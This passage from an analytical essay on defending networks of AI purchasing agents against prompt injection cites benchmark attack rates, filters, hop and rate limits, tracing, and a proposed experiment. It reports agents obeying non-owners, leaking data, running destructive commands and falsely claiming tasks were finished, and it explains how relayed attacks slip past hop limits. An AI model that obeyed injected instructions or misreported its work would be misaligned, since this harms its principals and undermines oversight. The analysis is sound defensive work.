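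*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) has the same strength and weakness. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tested agents with both benign requests and attacks. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts, Discord access, file systems and the ability to run commands on a computer. The study documents eleven cases, including agents obeying people who did not own them, disclosing sensitive information, carrying out destructive commands and passing unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The buying group therefore can't rely much on an agent's own assurance that nobody has tampered with it. The paper describes the study as exploratory and also reports some attacks that failed.

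### Injection rates in late 2026

Better numbers exist for single agents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Gray Swan chose 1,804 public-competition attacks that worked on many models and ran them in 37 scenarios. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data or send money.

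| Model | Attacker succeeds on first attempt | Succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | – | 9.2% |
| Most other frontier models | – | 24–53% |

Models have quickly become better at resisting malicious instructions, but even the best still fail under repeated attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a Gray Swan test of late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against the best model 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred would have been over 99%. So the model failed within a few attempts in some situations and resisted all hundred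 in others.

OpenAI's models also do better against some attacks than others. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in the kind of outside content a purchasing agent reads all day. OpenAI's test differs from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of figures can't be used to rank the companies.

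Suppose the hostile agent converts each of the nine honest agents in the buying group with the probability in the benchmark's 15-attempt column, and needs to convert three of them to succeed. The table shows its chance of success in two cases. In the first, each agent is converted independently of the others. In the second, all nine run the same model, and any message that converts one converts all.

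| Chance of converting each agent | Bound broken, agents independent | Bound broken, all or none convert |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| 9.2% | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| 24% | 37% | 24% |
| 53% | 94% | 53% |

With the best model and independent failures, the group would be very safe. If the failures were shared, the risk would be over 100 times higher, though still only 1%. With a typical frontier model, the bound gives little assurance whether or not failures are shared. These figures are rough, because persuading an agent to vote for a bad order may be easier or harder than persuading it to leak data.

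A fixed list of attacks also makes a model look more resistant than it is, as Anthropic itself warns. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark's makers updated the attacks. Some of the difference may come from other changes in the test.

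Attackers that adapt do much better still. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and let it try each one 200 times. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. This attacker had practised on the test scenarios, an advantage a stranger would normally lack.

All of those successful attacks came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possible hacking. This happened with about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter hadn't flagged those requests, so they may have contained the weaker attacks. The distinction makes little difference to a buyer, because the product includes both models and an attacker will use whichever one is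 vulnerable.

### Training and filtering

Training has probably done the most to bring the rates down. The pump firm can choose a resistant model for itself, but it can't choose the models its counterparties use, and in the buying group nine other firms make that choice. Newer and more capable models are not always harder to take over. The same automated attacker succeeded on 19.47% of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 when that model reasoned before answering, and on 90.93% against Opus 5.

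Filters add a second barrier. Anthropic uses one that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and another that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. With the first filter, the automated attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so the filter would help most where an attacker gets few tries. In a separate test of web-browsing agents, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none did with both filters on.

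It is less clear how well either defence would work against Microsoft's fourth attack. The benchmarks mostly test foreign instructions hidden in material that the agent reads for another purpose. In that attack, the intermediary's questions were polite, relevant to its supposed role and written by an agent in good standing. A filter strict enough to stop them might also block a seller's question about what the pumps are for. Anthropic says its automated audit of the model's behaviour has relatively thin coverage of situations with several agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended engagement with messages from outside agents, but a note added to the card cautions that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

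Unlike the Microsoft agents, the members of the buying group can exchange only votes, because they need nothing else from each other. If software rejects every message except "order" or "wait", a hostile member cannot send an instruction through the protocol and so cannot use it to convert the others. The agents must still read the seller's offer, which could contain an instruction. A form with fixed fields would reduce that risk but would also exclude useful remarks.

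### Hop limits, rate limits and tracing

Microsoft Research also proposes safeguards for the whole network, including limits on how far and fast messages travel, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and records for tracing a message to its source. It has not published tests of these safeguards, so the case for them is based on reasoning about how they would work.

A hop limit counts how often agents have passed a message on and stops it after a set number. If every agent forwards a message to r others and the limit is h hops, the message can reach at most

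r + r² + … + rʰ

agents. In Microsoft's test, each agent forwarded the message to one other, so a limit of two hops would have stopped it after two agents instead of six. In the buying group, two converts and the original attacker make three Byzantine members, which the protocol can tolerate. If each agent forwards to two others, however, the same limit allows 2 + 4 = 6 converts.

The limit does nothing against a hostile agent that writes to all nine members directly, since each message travels only one hop. It also fails if an agent rewrites the message, as the intermediary did, because software would treat it as a new message with a count of zero. The limit can also block honest trade, since a request for seals that goes from the pump firm to a seller, then to a wholesaler and a manufacturer, has already made three hops.

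Rate limits restrict how many others an agent can contact in a given time. Suppose each converted agent contacts c others before someone quarantines it, and converts each with probability p. On average it creates cp new converts. The outbreak tends to grow if cp is above 1 and eventually dies out if cp is below 1.

If each contact has a 1% chance of converting an agent (p = 1%), a converted agent could contact 99 others without starting a growing outbreak. With p = 53%, two contacts are too many. A rate limit that is useless on a network of weak models could therefore be enough on a network of strong ones, which is a good reason to combine rate limits with training. But an attacker that can retry raises p with every attempt, and an outbreak that dies out in a network of thousands may still convert three members of a group of ten before it ends.

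Microsoft's platform limited how often agents could act, and those limits eventually stopped the self-spreading message. But they took effect only after all six agents had disclosed their data, because the designers had set them for ordinary activity. A delay before an agent can pass on a request to a new contact would have given people more time to respond, provided someone was watching. With a 30-minute wait per hop, the message would have taken about three hours to reach six agents.

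Tracing helps after an attack has happened. As Microsoft Research points out, no single agent could see the whole path of the personal details in the fourth attack, but a record of who sent what to whom would show the attacker's request to the intermediary just before the intermediary's questions. An operator could then remove the attacker and warn everyone it had reached. Tracing also makes penalties fairer, because without it the owner of the agent that the attacker used would pay the fine or lose the deposit.

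On Microsoft's platform, one company could keep that record. In an open system, the pump firm, the seller and the intermediary's owner would each hold part of it, and none of them would have to share their part. Eon's team found that A2A does not carry the identity of whoever asked the question. An open system would need an agreed standard for attaching a message's history, and a firm might reasonably object that this history would show rivals who its suppliers are. Even a complete history may end at an account whose owner nobody can find.

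### Counting converts

Neither the laboratories' benchmarks nor the two network studies measure how many honest members one hostile agent can take over before someone stops it, which is the number that matters for a group under a fault-tolerant protocol. Researchers could measure it by putting ten agents with current models in a buying group, giving a human or automated attacker control of one, and letting the attacker revise its messages as it goes. They would repeat this with each defence switched on and off, both in groups that run one model and in groups that mix several.

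If a determined attacker almost never turned more than one other agent, a group of ten would have two Byzantine members and could still tolerate one ordinary fault. Designers could keep using the classical bound, with a margin for turned agents. If the attacker often turned three others, designers would need much larger groups or would have to stop members from sending one another free text.

The experiment should also record how many honest requests each defence blocks, and it should include attackers who work through an unwitting intermediary. If a defence stopped every hidden instruction but let these attackers' relayed requests through, it would score well on current benchmarks, and the agent would still leak its principal's medical schedule.

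Researchers could test the protective norm separately by starting several identical networks, posting the privacy manifesto in half of them, and running the same attacks in all of them. In some networks, they could post a persuasive but harmful manifesto instead. If agents adopted the harmful one just as readily, the resistance that Microsoft saw would have depended on which post happened to become popular first.
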